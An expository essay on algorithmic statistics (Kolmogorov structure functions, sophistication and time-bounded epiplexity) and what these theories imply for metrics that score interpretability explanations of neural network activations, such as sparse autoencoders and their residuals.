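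The theorem is surprising because a two-part code can be too long for two different reasons. Up to logarithmic terms, we can describe *x* and *S* together in K(S) + K(x|S) bits by starting with the model, or in K(x) + K(S|x) bits by starting with the data. The two sums are equal, so

K(S) + log₂|S| − K(x) = δ(x|S) + K(S|x)

The left side is the number of bits that the two-part code wastes. On the right, δ(x|S) is the lack of fit, and K(S|x) is the amount of information in the model that has nothing to do with *x*.

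Adapting an example from Vereshchagin and Shen, we can take the set of strings with 333 ones and remove one of them, *y*, at random. The coin string is still a typical member, so the fit is perfect. But the model's description now has to specify *y*, which takes about 913 more bits and raises the total from 923 to 1,836. The set of all strings fits much worse, yet its total is only 1,000 bits. So when we compare two particular models, the one with the shorter two-part code does not always fit better.

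Gács and colleagues had noticed that h(α) + α − K(x) seemed related to β(α). One direction is easy to prove. Since K(S|x) can't be negative, the best deficiency can't exceed the bits wasted by the shortest code. It was harder to show that the shortest code never has to fit the data less well in order to avoid irrelevant content.

Vereshchagin and Shen give a counting proof. Suppose a model *A* has 2¹⁰⁰ members and takes 40 bits to state, 10 of which have nothing to do with *x*.

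1. The string *x* must belong to about 2¹⁰ or more models of this complexity and size. If there were far fewer, a program could start from *x*, list the models that contain it, and pick out *A* by a number of fewer than 10 bits.
2. There are at most about 2⁴⁰ models of this complexity, with 2¹⁰⁰ members each, so they have at most 2¹⁴⁰ places for members between them. At most 2¹³⁰ strings can therefore belong to 2¹⁰ or more of the models.
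3. We collect these strings into new sets of 2¹⁰⁰ members each. There are about 2³⁰ new sets, and one of them contains *x*.
4. The number of that set takes 30 bits. As a model of *x*, it leaves no more noise than *A* did and costs 10 bits less to state.

However, a program that searches for these strings can't determine whether more will turn up, so it has to release them in batches, and there could be as many batches as models. To limit the number of batches, the program releases a string when it reaches 2¹⁰ memberships, together with every string that has reached half that number. At least 2⁹ more models must then appear before the next batch, so there are at most about 2³¹ batches.

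For any model that fits well but carries irrelevant content, there is therefore another with less of it that fits as well and is no more complex. This is why the model that gives the shortest two-part code at each level of complexity also has the best fit, or very nearly. A model with the best fit does not always give the shortest code, because it can still carry irrelevant content, as the set that leaves out *y* does.

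Vereshchagin and Shen explain why this is useful by imagining several scientists who compete to explain the same data. The scientists can't compare their models' deficiencies, because no program can compute those deficiencies. But each can report the length of the program and the size of the set, so they can look for the shortest total description. If they find it, the theorem guarantees that the model also fits about as well as any model of the same complexity can.

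### Every permitted curve occurs

The coin string reaches the sufficiency line almost at once, but other strings can behave very differently. The structure function of a string with *n* digits starts at *n* or lower, falls by at least one bit for each bit of model, and reaches zero when the model has K(x) bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that for every curve that satisfies these restrictions, some string has a structure function that follows it closely, with an error that depends on how complicated the curve is.

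Two strings of 1,000 digits, each with a complexity of 500 bits, illustrate the extremes. The first is 500 fair coin tosses followed by 500 zeros. A very short model ("the second half is all zeros") brings its curve to the sufficiency line, so it has almost no structure and 500 bits of noise. The second is what Vereshchagin and Shen call antistochastic. Its curve starts at 1,000 and falls by one bit for each bit of model, so no model much simpler than the string itself gives a shorter total description than "all strings of 1,000 digits". When the model approaches 500 bits, the noise drops abruptly from about 500 bits to zero. The minimal sufficient statistic is the string itself, so all 500 bits are structure.

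To show that such a string exists, we list every model that lies below the target curve and exclude all the strings these models contain. Together, the models are too small to cover all the strings of length *n*, so at least one string remains, and we take the first. The longer part of the proof shows that this string's structure function stays close to the curve as well as above it.

The two strings have the same length, complexity and shortest total, so we cannot tell from these numbers how much structure either string has. Because the drop is abrupt, we also cannot tell from a poor fit at one level of complexity how well a slightly more complex model could fit.

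### What the theory demands of an interpretability metric

To apply the theory to a network, we can let *x* be a record of its activations on a fixed set of inputs, rounded to a fixed precision. An explanation can serve as *S* only if it specifies which activations it allows. Alternatively, it can give a probability distribution *P* over possible activations, with −log₂ P(x) replacing log₂|S|. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that this changes the results only by logarithmic terms. For an SAE, the model could be the dictionary together with a rule for how often each feature is active and how large the errors tend to be. The second part of the code would then contain the feature strengths and errors on particular inputs.

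Variance explained and circuit faithfulness each give one number per explanation. The structure function is a curve, so the corresponding metric would record how many bits remain unexplained as the explanation grows. For example, researchers could enlarge an SAE's dictionary step by step, each time recording the length of the explanation and the number of bits still needed to encode the activations. Suppose a new group of features adds a million bits to the explanation. If the activations then take three million fewer bits to encode, the features have captured structure. If they take only a million fewer, we could have done as well by copying part of the noise into the explanation. If the reduction is smaller than that, the description is inefficient. Variance explained could rise in all three cases.

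This gives a stopping point, which Turner and colleagues could not find when they ranked a small transformer's connections by their effect. But the true curve is a minimum over all possible models, and researchers can only measure the models they try, so a measured curve is an upper bound on the true one. If the measured total stops falling, there may be no structure left, or the method may be unable to find any more of it.

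The theory also requires testing whether the residual is typical, because a small residual can still contain structure. Suppose an explanation treats the errors in an SAE's reconstruction as random, with positive and negative errors equally likely. If only 333 of 1,000 errors are positive, their signs alone can be described in 77 fewer bits than typical signs, however small the errors are. The explanation is therefore missing something systematic. Real SAE errors have structure of this general kind, since they are partly predictable from the activation.

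A large residual, on the other hand, can be harmless. The right model of the coin string shortens its description by less than 8% and leaves 913 bits of noise, but the string has no more structure to explain. A circuit that accounts for 70% of the variance in a behaviour might be complete or might lack an important part, and we can't tell which from the percentage.

A typical residual is not sufficient evidence either. In the table, the strings with 333 ones, the slice and the string alone all have a deficiency of zero, but the last two overfit. A metric based on this theory therefore also has to penalize the length of the explanation, so that the simplest explanation that leaves a typical residual scores best.

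How we encode the residual also matters. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that compressing it as far as possible can hide a bad fit. Suppose the data are 1,000 zeros, and we compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on 0. Under the best available compression, both models seem equally good, because a short program prints 1,000 zeros whichever model we start from. If we instead use the code that each model implies, encoding the data takes 1,000 bits with the fair coin and none with the other. An interpretability metric should likewise encode the residual under the explanation's own assumptions about noise, so that any structure missing from the explanation increases the total code length.

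It is less clear how far the main theorem applies to real explanations. It covers every model that a program can print, but researchers choose from narrow classes such as SAEs or circuits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi warn that their results do not transfer directly to the model classes of ordinary statistics, and describe them as truths in a "platonic world" that can guide work on those classes. The problem is that the counting proof builds the leaner model from scratch, so the new model may not correspond to an SAE even if *A* does.

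Vereshchagin and Shen prove a similar result for some restricted classes, by a much harder argument. One such class is the Hamming balls, each containing all strings that differ from a central string in at most a given number of digits. Such a ball somewhat resembles a reconstruction with a limit on its error. Without such a proof for SAEs, the SAE with the shortest two-part code could leave a less typical residual than another SAE of the same complexity, so researchers would have to test the residual separately.

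## What does sophistication measure, and does it apply to real data?

The structure function is a curve, but a single number for the amount of structure in the data would often be more useful. Moshe Koppel proposed one in the late 1980s and called it sophistication. It is roughly the model length at which the curve first meets the sufficiency line on Kolmogorov's plot. Some strings have very high sophistication, but there is a strong argument that real data never do.

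### Koppel's definition

Koppel split the description of a string *x* into a program P and an input D that P turns into *x*. P must halt on every input of the same length as D. As Vereshchagin and Shen report the definition, the sophistication of *x* is the length of the shortest such P for which P and D together are at most *c* bits longer than K(x). Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of astronomical observations, where P would contain the law of gravity and D the measurement errors.

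Vitányi also explains why P has to halt on every input. Without this rule, a general-purpose interpreter could serve as P for any data, with the shortest program for *x* as D. The interpreter has a fixed length, so every string would have a sophistication of about zero. The rule excludes the interpreter because it runs forever on some inputs.

The version with sets, which *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) uses, is closer to the structure function:

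soph_c(x) = the smallest K(S) such that *S* contains *x* and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

We get from Koppel's version to this one by running P on every input of the same length as D and collecting the outputs in a set. Vitányi proves that the two versions agree up to logarithmic terms. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a variant that limits the randomness deficiency of *x* in *S* instead of the total length.

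Sophistication is low at both extremes of complexity. A string of 1,000 zeros has a very short program, and the set containing only that string is nearly as easy to describe, so the string's sophistication is close to zero. The same is true of the first 1,000 binary digits of π, an example in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A string of 1,000 coin tosses also has near-zero sophistication, because it is a typical member of the set of all binary strings of that length. The coin string with 333 ones has a sophistication of at most about 10 bits, which is enough to specify the number of ones.

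Between the extremes, sophistication can be very high. Vitányi proves that for every length *n* there is a string whose sophistication is at least n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. For a string of a million bits, that is all but about 30 bits. Such a string contains almost no noise, and its simplest adequate explanation is the string itself.

### An answer that can jump

Sophistication can change greatly when *c* changes slightly. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that some strings of *n* digits have a complexity of about n − √n and a deficiency of about √n in every set noticeably simpler than the string. With a million digits, the complexity is about 999,000 bits. The set of all million-digit strings gives a two-part code 1,000 bits too long, and no other simple set does better. The sophistication therefore jumps from about zero to about 999,000 as *c* falls from a little over 1,000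 to a little under it.

We can't avoid the problem by setting *c* to a few bits, because most of the theory holds only up to logarithmic terms. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also show that only a limited number of models can come within a fixed allowance of the shortest description. So even for an ordinary random string, the structure function rises slightly above the sufficiency line in places.

Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow responded with coarse sophistication, which turns the allowance into a penalty, as *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) explains:

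csoph(x) = the smallest value of soph_c(x) + c, over all *c*

The million-digit string now scores about 1,000, since we can use the set of all strings as the model with a penalty of 1,000 bits. Coarse sophistication can't be much more than half the string's length, n. We can always use the string itself as the model, which gives a score of K(x), or the set of all strings, which gives a penalty of n − K(x). These add up to n, so the smaller is at most n/2.

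The new number is steadier, but the model that produces it may still be unstable. The antistochastic string with 1,000 digits and a complexity of 500 bits scores about 500 both with a model that treats the whole string as structure and with one that treats all of it as noise. A tiny change in how we count bits determines which model is selected.

### No program can compute it

Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that a program can approach h and λ from above. It runs all programs up to a given length in parallel and keeps the best model found so far. It eventually finds the right one, but it can never confirm that no better model will be found.

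Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no program can approach β, the best randomness deficiency, steadily from either side with any useful precision. As a program finds shorter descriptions of *x*, its estimate of the deficiency in any one model rises, but it also finds new models, which can lower the minimum.

Sophistication is just as hard to estimate. According to Vitányi, no program can approximate it to within n / (10 log n) bits for every string, even if we give the program K(x). For a string of a million bits, that margin is about 5,000 bits.

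### No proof can establish that it is high

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that Gregory Chaitin's 1974 incompleteness theorem prevents us from proving that even one particular string is highly sophisticated.

Suppose a system of axioms proves only true statements, and a 10,000-bit program can search through all its proofs. Suppose also that the system can prove that a specific string has a sophistication of over a million bits. Given the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to specify, the program could find the first such proof and print the string it is about. The string's complexity would then be at most about 10,020 bits. But sophistication can't exceed complexity by more than a constant, so the system would have proved a false statement.

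Every system of axioms therefore has a fixed limit, and no proof in the system can show that a particular string's sophistication exceeds it. Researchers couldn't prove that a network's activations contain more structure than this limit, however elaborate the mechanism they had found. Upper bounds are easier to prove, since any program that prints the activations provides one.

### A model that fits almost everything

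Besides these obstacles, an argument from Gács and colleagues suggests that sophistication is the wrong quantity to estimate, because nearly all strings have an adequate model that gives almost no information about them.

Let *k* be the complexity of *x*. We run all programs of up to *k* bits in parallel and list their outputs as they appear. The list eventually contains every string of complexity at most *k*, including *x*. It has nearly 2ᵏ members, so stating the position of *x* takes nearly *k* bits. The complete list can't serve as a model because a model's program must halt.

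We can, however, use an initial part of the list. Suppose the complete list has 13 strings. Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, we can cut it into the first eight strings, the next four and the last one. The program for the first piece needs only *k* and the number eight, and it halts once eight strings have appeared. The program for a later piece also needs the number of strings before that piece, which takes more bits.

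Real lists are far longer, but the first piece always contains more than half of the strings. If *x* is in this piece, the model takes only about log *k* bits, and the position of *x* takes nearly all of the *k* bits. The total is about K(x), so the piece is a sufficient statistic, and no other could be much simpler. Few strings need a much longer model. At most about one in a thousand appears so late in the list that its piece takes 11 extra bits to describe.

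The fit is excellent because *x* has no description much shorter than its position on the list. But that position contains everything specific about *x*. The piece depends on little more than the number *k*, so most strings of equal complexity have the same piece, whatever they contain. Gács and colleagues remark that, with the complete list as the model, the first *n* digits of π have the same minimal sufficient statistic as many random strings of about log *n* digits.

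We can see the damage in a string made by tossing a coin 1,000 times to get a block of digits, repeating the block 1,000 times, and flipping 1% of the resulting million digits at random. Most people would say that the block is the structure and the flips are the noise. The block takes 1,000 bits to state and the flips take about 81,000, so K(x) is about 82,000. An early piece of the list for *k* = 82,000 almost certainly contains this string. The piece takes a few dozen bits to describe, and the string's position in it takes about 82,000. The two descriptions have the same total length up to logarithmic terms, but the piece is much simpler than the block. The piece is therefore the minimal sufficient statistic, and the 1,000 bits of the block count as noise under the theory.

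The same argument applies to the Mona Lisa, whose minimal sufficient statistic was supposed to describe the painting up to its brush strokes. Vereshchagin and Shen use the example of an old recording with dust and scratches. Two different recordings can have the same minimal sufficient statistic, which they say "looks like a failure" because one might expect the statistic to contain the original sound.

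### Sophisticated strings and the halting problem

The strings that do have high sophistication are near the end of the list. They all contain information about the halting problem, the problem of telling which programs eventually halt. No program can solve it for all programs.

To see why, suppose the piece containing *x* comes so late in the listing that specifying the piece takes *s* extra bits. Given *x* and *k*, we can run the listing until *x* appears. So few strings remain at that point that we know the first *s* binary digits of the total number of strings. These digits are enough to work out which programs of up to about *s* bits halt, so *x* contains about *s* bits of information about halting.

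*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) turns this into an upper bound. Let H be the infinite sequence that records which programs halt. The halting information in *x* is K(x) − K(x|H), the number of bits we save in describing *x* if we can look up H. Up to logarithmic terms, the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic is at most the halting information in *x* plus K(K(x)), the number of bits needed to state *k*.

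Even a highly sophisticated string would not give us the kind of explanation we want. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a model made from a piece of the list contains the same information, up to logarithmic terms, as the number of strings below a certain complexity. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) likewise finds that a minimal sufficient statistic can solve the halting problem for programs up to a certain length, though it may also contain unrelated noise. We therefore learn almost nothing from the model if its halting information is low, and mostly about halting if it is high.

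### Could activations contain this information?

Computation can't create much halting information. Gács and colleagues prove that processing a string with a program can increase the string's information about another string by at most the program's length, up to a constant. Epstein gives the corresponding result for halting information. For random processes, the chance of gaining more than *m* bits is below about 2⁻ᵐ.

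A network computes its activations from its inputs and weights, and training computes the weights from data, code and random numbers. The activations can therefore contain halting information only if the inputs, data, code or random numbers already did. The chance that the random numbers supply 50 bits of it is roughly one in 10¹⁵. Text can contain proofs that particular programs halt, but a computer could derive these from a few axioms, so they add little halting information.

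For data from the outside world, Epstein relies on Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate. Under this postulate, a sequence with a short mathematical definition and a string that we can locate in the physical world with short instructions share hardly more bits of information than the definition and instructions take to write. H has a short definition, so no string that is easy to locate should contain much halting information. The postulate is not a theorem, but it is hard to see how a training set could have acquired halting information.

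If Epstein is right, the unrestricted sophistication of any network's activations is close to zero, so a transformer that adds numbers using a Fourier transform would score about the same as one with random weights. Auto-interpretability scores also fail to separate large trained networks from random ones, because they are high for both.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi report that Levin gave the same reason for never publishing an early result on the structure function. They object that his statement is imprecise, because the curve reaches the sufficiency line by the time the model is as long as the halting information, but may reach it much sooner. For example, the longest-running program of at most *n* bits that eventually halts has about *n* bits of halting information, yet it is a random string with almost no sophistication. The objection is correct, but the upper bound still holds, and Epstein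 needs only the upper bound.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi also suggest that data without a simple sufficient model may be common, for instance when a complex process produces only a small sample. This is plausible if the models come from a narrow class. But if every finite set is allowed as a model, the description of the process would have to contain the halting information, and we would still need to explain how the process came to contain it.

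### Restricting the models

Epstein concludes that we can separate a model from noise only if we substantially limit both the models and the codes for them. He compares the unrestricted theory to astrology, which rules out nothing, whereas meteorology rules out a tropical storm and snowfall in New York within the same hour. Similarly, a class of models that quickly reaches the shortest possible description for every realistic string can't be wrong about any of them. A class of Markov chains, which predict each digit from the few before it, is wrong about some strings that a simple program could print, because it gives them needlessly long descriptions. A short description in this class is therefore informative.

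The founders of the theory largely agree. Gács and colleagues write that one must first use background knowledge to choose a class of models, which determines what meaning the data can have, and then look for the best model in that class. In response to the apparent failure, Vereshchagin and Shen suggest accepting the theory as a description of which models are possible, "even if this curve is of no philosophical importance". Alternatively, they suggest restricting the models or adding conditions they must meet. They describe algorithmic statistics as more theoretical than practical, but useful as a guide for comparing models.

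Epstein doubts that restricting the class is a complete solution. Vereshchagin and Shen have proved that structure functions can still take a wide range of shapes for some restricted classes, but Epstein points out that such proofs use H to construct a string from the desired shape. If the shape is simple and the string is complex, almost all of the string's complexity must be halting information, so the proofs show only that exotic strings have these shapes. Epstein acknowledges that a different proof might find many strings with each shape, which could avoid this problem.

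We can see without such a proof that ordinary strings can have interesting curves in a restricted class. For the repeated block with 1% of its digits flipped, suppose we allow only models that consist of a block, or part of one, and an error rate. This rules out the pieces of the list, so an adequate model has to include essentially the whole block, which takes about 1,000 bits. This is the answer we wanted from the start, and the string contains almost no halting information. Epstein's point about the proofs still holds, but it doesn't show that restricted sophistication is trivial for real data.

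If the model class is restricted, however, the second part of the code may no longer be noise. Gács and colleagues consider the class in which each model states only the number of ones. For the alternating string 1010…10 with 1,000 digits, the best model in this class is the set of 1,000-digit strings with 500 ones, and the second part needs about 995 bits to identify the string within that set. The string has no noise, but these bits are needed because no model in the class can express the alternating pattern.

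### What sophistication demands of a metric

An interpretability metric based on sophistication would report the length of the simplest explanation whose total code length is within *c* bits of the minimum. Nobody can compute that minimum, K(x), so researchers would have to use the best total in their chosen class of explanations instead. They would also have to report *c*, because the same data can produce very different results with different values of *c*.

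Suppose researchers train three SAEs on the same activations and get these code lengths, in millions of bits:

| SAE | Model | Total | Excess over best total | Model + excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 103 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 4 | 100.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Large | 16 | 100 | 0 | 16 |

Raising the allowance *c* from 0.4 million to 0.5 million bits, a change of only 0.1% of the total, lowers the answer from 16 million bits of structure to 4 million. The researchers should therefore show how the answer depends on *c*, because reporting it for only one value would be misleading. Here the medium SAE is the answer for every allowance from 0.5 million bits up to just under 3 million, which makes it a more robust choice than the large one.

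The last column corresponds to coarse sophistication. It favours the small SAE by only half a million bits, so a slightly different code could reverse the order and change the explanation while hardly changing the score. Researchers who want to know which features are real need the explanation to be stable, not just the score.

The metric also needs a restricted class of explanations and a fixed code for stating them. SAEs with a set format for the dictionary and feature strengths meet this requirement. A format that allows any program as the explanation and any string as its input is too broad. It allows the pieces of the list even if every program must halt, and it also allows the general-purpose interpreter if programs don't have to halt. In either case, the metric could count the whole mechanism as noise.

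## What counts as structure when computing time is limited?

Another way to restrict the models is to limit how long they may run. A time limit excludes the lists of program outputs that make sophistication trivial for real data, because those lists take far too long to produce. It also changes what counts as structure and what counts as noise, since a pattern that takes too long to find can't be used to shorten a description.

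### Noise from a short program

Software usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. JAX, a library for numerical computing, does this by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The generator and the seed describe the output completely, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits. With unlimited time, we could find this description by trying all 2²⁵⁶ seeds. No computer could finish that search, and if the generator is good, there is no faster way to find a pattern.

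Cryptographers make this exact by considering every test that runs in polynomial time, which means time limited by a fixed power of the seed's length. A test accepts some strings and rejects others, and its advantage is the difference between how often it accepts the generator's output and how often it accepts real coin tosses. For a good generator, the largest advantage, ε, is negligible. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but can't be reversed by any fast program. Modern cryptography also relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

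Sophistication no longer distinguishes between strings if we just add a time limit. If a clock stops a general-purpose interpreter when time runs out, the interpreter halts on every input, so Koppel's definition no longer excludes it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows that this interpreter is then an adequate model for every string, which gives all strings the same tiny sophistication.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

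The paper's alternative applies to a random variable X, usually a whole dataset, instead of a single string. A model is a program P that represents a probability distribution. Within T steps, P must be able to draw a sample from the distribution and also to compute the probability of any given string. P\* is the program that meets these conditions and minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over X. If several programs tie, P\* is the shortest. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

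- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P\*|, is the number of bits of structure
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], is the number of bits of noise

The pseudorandom generator shows why P must be able to compute probabilities. A program that picks a random seed and runs the generator can draw samples quickly. But to compute the probability of a given string, it would have to determine which seeds produce that string. With unlimited time it could, and the generator's output would have 256 bits of noise. Within a realistic time limit, the best model of the output is a million coin tosses, so the output has a million bits of noise and almost no structure.

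A theorem in the paper confirms this. If a generator produces *n* bits and the model must run in polynomial time, then

n − 2 − nε < H(X) ≤ n + c and S(X) ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. For a million bits and an ε of 10⁻¹², nε is only a millionth of a bit.

The proof uses a model's code length as a fast test to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. A model that saves *t* bits on a string must give that string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to one, so the model can save *t* bits on at most 2^(n−t) strings, and *n* coin tosses produce one of these with a probability of at most 2^−t. If the generator produced them noticeably more often, the test would succeed, which is impossible. Summing over *t* shows that the average saving is at most about 1 + nε bits. The model that assumes coin tosses needs only n + c bits in total, so the best model can use almost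 no bits to describe structure.

Proving that any data have high epiplexity is harder. A second theorem, which also assumes that one-way functions exist, shows that epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log *n* for some random variables on *n* bits. The proof uses data that are easy to predict with a secret key. Any short model can succeed for only a tiny share of the keys, and there are so few short models that they all fail for at least one key. The bound guarantees very little structure, because log₂ *n* only doubles, from about 20 to 40, when the data grow from a million bits to a trillion. The evidence that real data contain more structure than this comes from experiments.

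One experiment used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Transformers had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 their predictions soon became almost perfect, so there was little structure or noise. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data were all noise to them. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, which gave high epiplexity and moderate noise. The three rules are equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes them.

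### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice the model is a trained neural network. Its length can't simply be the size of its weights, because a billion-weight network trained on only a few examples has learned very little. Both estimates in the paper instead encode the training run, which a receiver can repeat to obtain the same weights.

The prequential estimate starts with a sender and a receiver who have the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of data using this network's predictions. Both then train their copies on the batch, and the sender uses the improved network to encode the next one. Suppose four batches of 1,000 tokens take 8, 5, 4 and 3.5 bits per token in turn, for a total of 20,500 bits. These bits encode both the data and the trained network. If encoding the same data with the final network would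 take 3 bits per token, or 12,000 bits, the estimate for the network alone is the remaining 8,500 bits. This is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. For random data the loss never falls, so the area is zero.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls this a heuristic for two reasons. Both totals are only upper limits on the length of the shortest possible descriptions, so their difference is not a limit on anything. And even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take too long to run.

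Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly answer the first criticism in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They prove that the area is, on average, at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code that suits the weights this training procedure tends to produce. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as we could infer from its weights and the training procedure. This assumption fails if the network fits the data badly or memorises them almost completely, and nobody can check it directly. Three of the 99 networks they trained on one image dataset fitted so badly that the area was negative, which a description length can't be. Nobody could write out the code in their theorem either, so the question of running time remains.

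The result also depends on which data we use to measure the final loss. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, with a total loss of about 1,000 bits on the first pass, and then memorises them over many more passes. Its final loss on these labels is zero, so the estimate is 1,000 bits of structure. On new examples, its loss is still at least one bit per label, so using that as the final loss gives an estimate of zero or less. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use new examples because they want to know what a model learns from fine-tuning that carries over to other data. Someone who wants to explain everything the network has stored would have to count the memorised labels too.

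### Encoding a student network

The requential estimate avoids paying for the data. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) give the full method in *Requential Coding*. A teacher network trains on real data, and a student network learns from the teacher:

1. The student generates numbered candidate batches of data, using a pseudorandom generator whose seed the receiver also has.
2. The sender chooses a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits its number.
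3. The receiver, who has an identical copy of the student, generates the same batch from the number.
4. Both copies of the student train on the batch, and the process repeats.

The number takes about as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student. The divergence is how many extra bits, on average, it takes to encode the teacher's data with a code designed for the student's. If the teacher predicts heads 90% of the time and the student 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss. When the student reaches 80%, it falls to 0.05. If both predict 50%, the divergence is zero, even though each toss is as unpredictable as possible. Adding up the divergences over the whole training run gives the estimated length of the student.

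This is the rigorous estimate, because the messages are a real code for the student and decoding them takes about as long as ordinary training. Sending them would be impractical because the sender may need to search through an enormous number of candidates. But researchers can measure the code's length by sampling directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. For transformers with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that the code took less than 4 bits per parameter, compared with more than 32 for the full prequential code.

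The length still isn't exact. Qiu and colleagues point out that the code describes the student, not the teacher, and that it never gets shorter when the student forgets something. The student also may not be the best possible model. A better model would lower the total, but its own code could be longer or shorter than the student's, so even a rigorous code for the student gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on epiplexity.

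*From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports requential estimates for 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. The limit was 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly enough to train a network with 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens and then run it on another 5 billion. Text had the most structure. Images had the least, although they contained the most information in total, because over 99% of that information was noise. Qiu and colleagues also tested two null cases, uniformly random strings and trivially repeating ones, and found little structure in either using the requential code. The full prequential code gave similar totals for random strings, images and text.

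The paper also gives a formula based on scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. When computation is not the limit, the formula yields about 90 billion bits of structure and 2.7 trillion bits of noise for a trillion tokens of text. For a trillion tokens of 32 × 32 pixel images, it yields about 5 billion bits of structure and 3.3 trillion bits of noise. These numbers come from the prequential heuristic, so the comparison between text and images is more reliable than the individual values.

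### A residual can be noise on one budget and structure on another

We can apply the same idea to what an explanation leaves out. Suppose researchers try to encode the residual of an SAE with three models that need increasing amounts of computation, and get these lengths in millions of bits:

| Model of the residual | Model | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random errors | 0 | 10 | 10 |
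| Linear function of the activation | 0.2 | 9 | 9.2 |
| Small transformer | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

If the budget covers only the first model, the whole residual is noise. If it also covers the transformer, 4 million of those bits are predictable, and the model that predicts them takes only 1.5 million bits. The residual is the same in both cases, so calling it noise is incomplete unless we also state the budget.

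Failing to find structure by training a network is even weaker evidence that none exists. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each independently active half the time, and the sign of one residual component depends on whether an even or odd number of 20 of them are active. The sign can be computed exactly from all 20, but knowing only 19 doesn't help predict it. Specifying which features matter takes only about 138 bits, plus a short program to count them, so over 5,000 inputs the right model would replace 5,000 bits of noise with a few hundred bits of structure. This counts as structure under epiplexity because the program is short and fast. But training might never find it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites a proof that learning such a rule from random examples takes exponentially many of them unless the learner has a large memory.

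The budget also has to specify what information the learner has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. Interpretability researchers are an extreme case, because they have the network's weights. Given the inputs and enough time to run the network, they can reproduce every activation exactly, which leaves neither noise nor structure. A useful scoring method must therefore withhold the weights, penalize their use, or allow less time than the network takes to run.

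### Is a mechanism then relative to the observer?

One objection to this dependence on a budget is that a network performs the same calculations whoever studies it, so its mechanism shouldn't change when someone buys a faster computer.

Epiplexity depends on the time limit, but its value is objective once the data, the time limit and the programming language are fixed. Extra time can't make the best total description longer, because every model that was available before is still available. The savings from a weaker program are therefore real, even if a stronger program can save more.

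The structure that a weaker program finds may not be the mechanism. In another experiment from *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, transformers had to predict the result of 64 steps of the cellular automaton rule 54. Some predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. The researchers think these networks were learning how moving patterns in the rows travel and collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks did better and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned the simple rule. The moving patterns are real and help with prediction, but the automaton only applies its rule to each cell and its neighbours.

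The best model can even include steps that the source of the data never takes. The same paper generated sequences from random tables of transition probabilities between eight symbols and hid part of each table from the transformer. The generating program only looked up probabilities, but the transformer also learned to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. Likewise, the best fast model of a network's activations could contain calculations that the network doesn't perform.

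The objection therefore shows that epiplexity shouldn't be treated as a measure of mechanism. It doesn't rule out using a time limit to define noise, because "no program can predict the residual within this time limit" is either true or false.

### Scoring explanations within a budget

Epiplexity measures the structure in data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes it for choosing training data but doesn't use it to score explanations of a network, and there seems to be no published attempt to do so since. The nearest work is *Compositional Objectives*, in which Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) trained image networks to maximise an approximation of the epiplexity of their internal representations. They prove that two representations can have the same score even when a linear rule classifies perfectly using one and no better than chance using the other. In *Defining and Generating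 Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) also treat the model part of a two-part code as structure, but they apply this to strings and images.

As with the structure function, each explanation would have to give probabilities for the activations, but a program would have to compute them within a stated time. The score would be two numbers, the length of the program and the bits of noise it leaves, reported with the time limit and the information the program receives. Researchers would repeat the measurement with longer time limits. If the noise stayed the same over a thousandfold increase in computing time, that would be much better evidence that the residual is noise than one failed attempt to predict it.

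For some questions, we can base the budget on the network itself. To find out whether later layers use the residual, we can limit tests to the amount of computation those layers perform. The later layers are one such test, so if no test within the limit can distinguish the residual from random noise, replacing the residual with that noise would hardly change how often the network gives each output.

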